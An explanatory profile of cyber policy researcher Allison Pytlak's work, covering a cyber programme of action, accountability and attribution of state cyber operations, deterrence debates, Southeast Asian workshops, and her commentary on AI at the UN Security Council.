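In her 2018 post, Pytlak warned against applying the language of arms control to cyberspace. She wrote that it was futile to look for the physical equivalent of a "cyber bomb", because cyber bombs don't exist. WILPF took the same position in Reaching Critical Will's *Cyber peace and security*, a fact sheet that stresses that cyberspace is overwhelmingly civilian. Yet in February 2021 Pytlak published *Programming action*, a briefing paper on what cyber diplomats could learn from small arms control.

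Pytlak was borrowing a type of agreement, which does not require treating code as a gun. In 2001 UN members had adopted a programme of action on the illicit trade in small arms, which Reaching Critical Will had followed for nearly two decades. She was still writing about it in July 2021, recalling in *More of the same, or can things change?* that the final day of its 2018 review conference had lasted eighteen hours. Egypt and France proposed a programme of action for cyberspace in 2020, and more than 50 states came to support it. Some of them wanted to model it on the small arms programme, and Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, also compared the two.

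Pytlak explained the instrument at length in *Advancing a Global Cyber Programme of Action* (2022), which the Canadian government commissioned. A programme of action is politically binding. Governments promise to carry out a list of steps, usually with follow-up meetings to check progress, but they do not take on the legal duties of a treaty. This made it a possible compromise between states that wanted a cyber treaty and those that thought the existing norms were enough. Canada co-sponsored the proposal and so had an interest in a favourable paper, but Pytlak advised governments to check first whether a programme of action was the right kind of instrument.

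The comparison works up to a point. Suppose an army loses a crate of rifles. Under the small arms programme, its government should have kept records, guarded the depot and ensured that the manufacturer marked each rifle. An officer can count the rifles and see that some are missing. If police recover one abroad, they can try to trace it by its serial number.

Now suppose that a thief copies a program from an intelligence agency, and that the program can shut down hospital computers. The original is still in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. An inspector who found a copy might not know what it was for, because security staff use similar tools to test their own defences. The political scientist Joseph Nye, quoted in the Belfer Center's *Aoibheann Thinnes*, wrote that a weapon and a non-weapon may differ by "a single line of code", or only by the user's intent. If somebody uses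 the program on a hospital, investigators may learn what it did without being able to prove who sent it. In her yearbook chapter, Pytlak adds that states work through proxies and that naming a culprit is technically difficult and has political consequences.

A cyber programme could not keep track of what governments own, so it would have to deal with their conduct. Its members would promise not to attack targets such as hospitals, and they would report on how they were carrying out the norms and help poorer countries protect their networks. Supporters wanted the programme to build on the norms already agreed and concentrate on this kind of practical help.

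Pytlak also warned against repeating the weaknesses of the older programmes. The small arms text contains many qualifiers such as "when possible" and "as appropriate", which make it easy for a reluctant government to avoid acting. She urged the drafters of a cyber programme to be ambitious from the start, because such agreements seldom improve later and loopholes are likely to stay. She wanted the programme to include reporting or review to close the gap between the norms and what states do. Reporting would show which governments had written policies and trained staff, but it would do less about a government that attacked a hospital and left the attack out of its report, unless others could establish that it was responsible.

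## What does she do at the Stimson Center?

Pytlak was a nonresident fellow at the Stimson Center before she joined its staff to run a new Cyber Program. The center said in an undated announcement that the programme would look for tools to deter malicious cyber behaviour and address the harm it causes. The first aim it listed was to advance international norms of cyber behaviour.

She had started by 4 May 2023, when the Swiss embassy in Washington hosted a workshop that the Stimson Center ran with EU Cyber Direct, the European Union's cyber diplomacy project. The date comes from Stimson's *Fostering Accountability in Cyberspace* (2023), and EU Cyber Direct's account under the same title lists her among the opening speakers as Program Lead. She still used that title in September 2024, in an editor's note to Taylor Grossman's *Deterrence and Accountability* (2024). By 13 May 2025 she was the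 programme's director, according to Stimson's *Cyber Accountability in Motion* (2025), and her Stimson profile still listed her as Senior Fellow and Director in July 2026.

Her main subject there is cyber accountability, or ways to make states or other actors answer for cyber operations that break law or norms. Stimson took up the subject before she ran the programme. In January 2022 it urged the UN's second OEWG on cyber security to support research on accountability, according to the project list in its *Cyber Accountability*.

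Pytlak and James Siebens, a Stimson fellow who works on defence strategy, edited the project's first long study, *Advancing Accountability in Cyberspace* (2024). The contributors looked for lessons in ten case studies, on subjects including the ozone treaty and private security companies. The introduction distinguishes negative accountability, or punishing violations, from positive accountability, or answering for a duty such as keeping networks resilient. Most cyber policy had concentrated on punishment, although eight of the 11 UN cyber norms cover actions states should take rather than actions they should avoid.

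In her own chapter, Pytlak compared the Arms Trade Treaty with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinate their export controls. She concluded that rules should cover behaviour rather than particular technologies, and that states need incentives to comply. The comparison with small arms had led to similar conclusions.

### From an attack to a response

The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) describes a workshop that Pytlak and Christopher Painter of the Cyber Policy Group ran at Geneva Cyber Week. The workshop used a hypothetical case in which somebody floods the websites of several cities with traffic for weeks. Residents can't check transport schedules, pay municipal bills or book health appointments, and false stories about the disruption spread online. To hold anyone accountable, the government has to detect the operation, attribute it,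 judge it against law or norms, and respond.

Detection is easy here because the websites stop working. It is much harder when intruders want to stay hidden, as in the China-linked Volt Typhoon campaign, which gained access to American critical infrastructure that it could later disrupt. Siebens and Pytlak (2025) add in *Beyond Denial* that many businesses and public bodies lack the money and skills to protect themselves, and that the volume of threats has overwhelmed sectors such as education.

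Attributing a cyberattack has three parts. Technical attribution identifies the computers and people behind the attack. Legal attribution determines whether a state is responsible for those people's actions, which under international law depends on whether they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Political attribution is a government's decision to accuse someone, publicly or privately. A poorer country may need a security company or a foreign intelligence service for technical attribution. Investigators who identify a hacker may still not know whether the hacker works for a government. The governments that are best at attribution often won't release enough evidence for outsiders to check their conclusions. There is no agreed standard of proof, and accused states usually call the accusation political. Some researchers have proposed an independent attribution body,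 but Siebens and Pytlak think governments are unlikely to create one and would themselves settle for common standards of evidence, at least at the national or regional level.

The next problem is deciding which rule the attack broke. States disagree about how international law applies in cyberspace, and only about three dozen countries, along with the European Union and the African Union, have published their interpretations. States also haven't agreed on a test for when a cyberattack amounts to a use of force or an armed attack. Flooding the websites would probably fall well below either threshold, as most malicious operations do. Even when governments publicly accuse someone, they often don't name the law or norm at issue, so the accusation does nothing to reinforce it.

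The possible responses all have weaknesses:

- The United States has sanctioned hundreds of people and organisations over cyber operations since 2015, while Grossman counted 12 on the EU's list in 2024. Siebens and Pytlak write that narrow scope, poor enforcement and unclear purposes can limit the effect.
- Prosecutors can charge hackers and make it hard for them to travel, but foreign officials have immunities in domestic courts, and criminals exploit differences between legal systems.
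- A victim state can take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful but that the law permits against a state that broke it first. Governments are often unsure when they may use them.
- Public blame is cheaper, but it may also annoy a country whose cooperation the victim needs on something else.

### Does public blame work?

Siebens and Pytlak largely accept the usual complaint that governments carry on as before after being "named and shamed". They see little sign that the governments accused so far have held back. But they argue that a public statement also shows which behaviour a government considers unacceptable, so many statements together can reinforce norms over time. They want governments to cite the rule that an attacker broke and to combine blame with stronger measures.

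The report gives no evidence of this cumulative effect, even though the United States had been publicly attributing operations for about a decade. About six months later, participants in a 2026 discussion in Geneva thought the effect of public statements on behaviour was unclear and "potentially waning", according to Stimson's account. They valued the statements more as a way for governments to answer to victims and the public. This is a more modest but better reason for public blame, because people have an interest in knowing who attacked them even if the attacker doesn't stop.

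Other sceptics reject cyber deterrence altogether. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, whom Siebens and Pytlak quote, argue that states have in effect agreed to compete hard in cyberspace while staying short of armed conflict. They see constant contact between rivals as normal and think governments should contest it continuously instead of hoping that threats will prevent it. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, also describe the effectiveness of cyber deterrence as disputed, but they want to rethink it rather than give it up.

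Siebens and Pytlak reply that nobody should expect deterrence to work while governments keep their limits vague. If a state won't say what it would punish, its rivals will test it until they meet a serious response. They also don't think good defences deter much, because a hacker who fails to enter a network loses very little and may learn something about it, whereas an army that fails to take a city loses soldiers and equipment. They recommend that governments state clear red lines, agree on them with allies, and punish violations with sanctions, prosecutions and other lawful measures. They accept that declaring an offensive cyber capability can send a useful signal, but suggest pairing the declaration with a promise not to target critical infrastructure.

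Siebens and Pytlak argue that deterrence fails more for lack of political resolve than for technical reasons. But they also write that policymakers often avoid imposing serious consequences because the benefits of cyber deterrence "do not, or rarely, outweigh the costs". If so, the governments that hold back are being sensible. Elsewhere they call the costs of the present situation unacceptably high, and they never quite reconcile the two statements. Espionage makes deterrence harder still, since states that spy on each other don't want to set harsh penalties they might face themselves.

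Microsoft paid for *Beyond Denial*. One of its policy directors, John Hering, commented on the draft and spoke at the launch, where Pytlak also appeared, according to the Stimson Center event notice. Microsoft also funded Hurel and Mott's paper, which Siebens and Pytlak use as support. The conclusion that governments must impose punishment because companies can't carry the burden alone suits Microsoft. But it is hard to dispute, since only governments can impose sanctions or bring criminal charges.

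The report's figures on the size of the threat deserve more caution. They include Microsoft's reported 600 million blocked attacks a day and Cloudflare's 21.3 million blocked attempts to overwhelm websites in 2024. Counts of blocked attacks are a poor measure of harm. The hourly rate given for Cloudflare, 4,870, is also about twice what the annual total implies.

### Brussels, Bangkok and Singapore

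*Beyond Denial* drew partly on closed meetings held in Brussels, Bangkok and Washington in 2025, under a rule that forbids participants from revealing who said what.

EU Cyber Direct organised the Brussels workshop on 26 March 2025, and Stimson helped run it. EU Cyber Direct's *Global and Actor-Specific Perspectives on Cyber Accountability and Deterrence* lists academics, security experts, company representatives, civil society and diplomats from EU member states among the participants. One session covered how well the EU's Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, a set of joint responses that includes sanctions, could be applied outside the EU. The other covered how to adapt deterrence to different attackers.

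EU Cyber Direct's summary only lists these topics, but Siebens and Pytlak describe several disagreements from the 2025 consultations as a whole. People disagreed about whether deterrence was already working. Severe attacks are fairly rare, which may mean that states fear the consequences, but lower-level crime keeps growing despite more regulation. Some governments argued that keeping their thresholds vague helps to deter attackers, a view Siebens and Pytlak reject. The word "deterrence" was also a problem, because some people associate it with nuclear weapons and others with aggression.

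The Bangkok meeting in April was mainly a training workshop. Officials from Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam spent two and a half days on international law, the UN norms, attribution and deterrence, and then applied them to a fictional attack on the region. Stimson and ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, ran the workshop with support from Canada's foreign ministry. Pytlak told ICT4Peace that the workshop put into practice Stimson's idea of itself as a "think and do" tank.

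Her account of the workshop, published by Stimson, shows why the European approach may not transfer easily. Many participants said their countries lacked legal frameworks or policies for carrying out the norms. Governments in the region tended to raise an attack privately, or to ask the suspected country to help stop attacks from its territory, without assigning blame. This may stop an attack sooner, but it leaves no public record that a rule was broken, so it adds little to the cumulative effect that Siebens and Pytlak hope for.

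The argument continued at a roundtable in Singapore on 22 October 2025, with more than 40 people from over ten countries, mostly members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Pytlak introduced the Stimson Center's work and later wrote about the discussion in the center's *Who Answers for Cyberattacks?* (2025). Some participants said that attribution can take many forms and that public shaming need not be the preferred one. Others valued it for signaling what is unacceptable and showing citizens that the government is acting.

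Singapore itself had recently tried something in between by publicly identifying a hacking group, UNC3886, in its first such attribution. Danielle Yeow of the National University of Singapore said the move "signals seriousness while preserving ambiguity". Benjamin Ang of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies argued that positive accountability can make punishment unnecessary, because a country that meets its duties may prevent the incident.

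Participants discussed a joint ASEAN statement on how international law applies in cyberspace, which would make members' conduct more predictable. They also considered common standards of evidence to reduce suspicion that accusations are political. Some pointed out that the region already has many cyber training projects, which may overlap. That complaint could apply to Stimson's own workshop. Neither of Pytlak's accounts measures whether the training changed what any government does. Thailand published its position on international law after the Bangkok meeting, but it was already drafting the document when the meeting took place.

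The work led to *Fostering Cyber Accountability in Southeast Asia* (Manantan, 2026), a Canadian-funded report published in June 2026. Mark Bryan Manantan wrote it, so its findings are his rather than Pytlak's. In Singapore, he had described accountability in the region as "patchy but trending upwards".

### Online scams

According to the Singapore discussion, criminals rather than governments are behind much of the recent growth in malicious activity. But a state that gives them a safe haven still bears some responsibility. Pytlak has worked on this problem with Brian Eyler, Courtney Weatherby and other Stimson colleagues, focusing on the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where criminal groups run large-scale online fraud.

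In their policy memo, they argued that scams targeting Americans threaten national security and require a unified government response, coordinated with allies that face the same risk, according to a Stimson Center summary. They also wrote *Countering Digital Deception*, a Stimson Center explainer on how the countries whose citizens lose money to scams are responding. With Caitlin Goodman, Pytlak wrote about scammers who use satellite technology and called for stronger enforcement and more corporate responsibility. Foreign governments may find it easier to put pressure on satellite companies than on the criminals who use their services.

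The Stimson Center also lists publications she wrote with Carolyn Gruber on cyber and climate risks in the Caribbean and with Dan Grazier on whether the United States needs an independent Cyber Force.

### The end of the UN working group

At Stimson, Pytlak kept following the UN's second OEWG, and in July 2024 the Cyber Program presented its accountability study at an event alongside the group's talks. The group's mandate ended in July 2025. Hurel writes in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* that governments had "significantly watered down" the final report and that the session finished earlier than many had expected. The group agreed to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

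Pytlak's commentary on the final session is titled *Cyber Diplomacy 2.0: From Process to Impact*, according to the Stimson Center. In a later Stimson Center article, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, she explained that the Global Mechanism replaces the earlier temporary working groups and expert groups. The mechanism was slow to start, and LetsTalkCyber's notice for an online event on 25 March 2026, *What does the multistakeholder community want from the UN Global Mechanism?*, described it as still preparing for its first organisational session.

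A permanent forum saves governments from repeatedly negotiating a new group, but it doesn't by itself make anyone obey the norms. Siebens and Pytlak argued in *Beyond Denial* that norms will deter states only if someone consistently identifies violations and imposes consequences. They thought this would require ways to attribute attacks and judge disputes without political bias. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended an independent accountability mechanism in 2023.

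### Her views on AI

Pytlak has written about AI mainly as it affects cyber security and the UN Security Council. In her early 2026 article on the Council, she explained that machine learning can help attackers find software weaknesses on a larger scale, write more convincing phishing messages and impersonate people with deepfakes. It can also help defenders spot intrusions faster than human analysts and respond more quickly. In October 2025, Siebens and Pytlak judged that the net effect was unclear and that better defensive tools had not yet noticeably reduced the number of threats.

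She also wrote that poorer countries "may import vulnerabilities faster than capabilities" if they adopt AI before they have basic cyber security. This applies the lesson of her capacity-building work to AI.

The article responded to a statement on AI that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December 2025, when all four were on the Council. She welcomed the statement's reminder that uses of AI must comply with international law. She also thought it was useful that the statement did not address who should govern AI, since Council members could follow the security risks without first settling that dispute.

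Pytlak and Kathleen Scoggin had covered the dispute in the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, about the Council's debate of 24 September 2025. The United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and Russia said that Council work would duplicate talks elsewhere, including those on autonomous weapons. Guterres repeated his call for a ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control, which Pytlak and Scoggin reported without endorsing. They thought speakers had raised too wide a range of problems and that the Council needed a narrower focus. They suggested that regular briefings on how AI affects the conflicts already on the Council's agenda might be a practical way forward.
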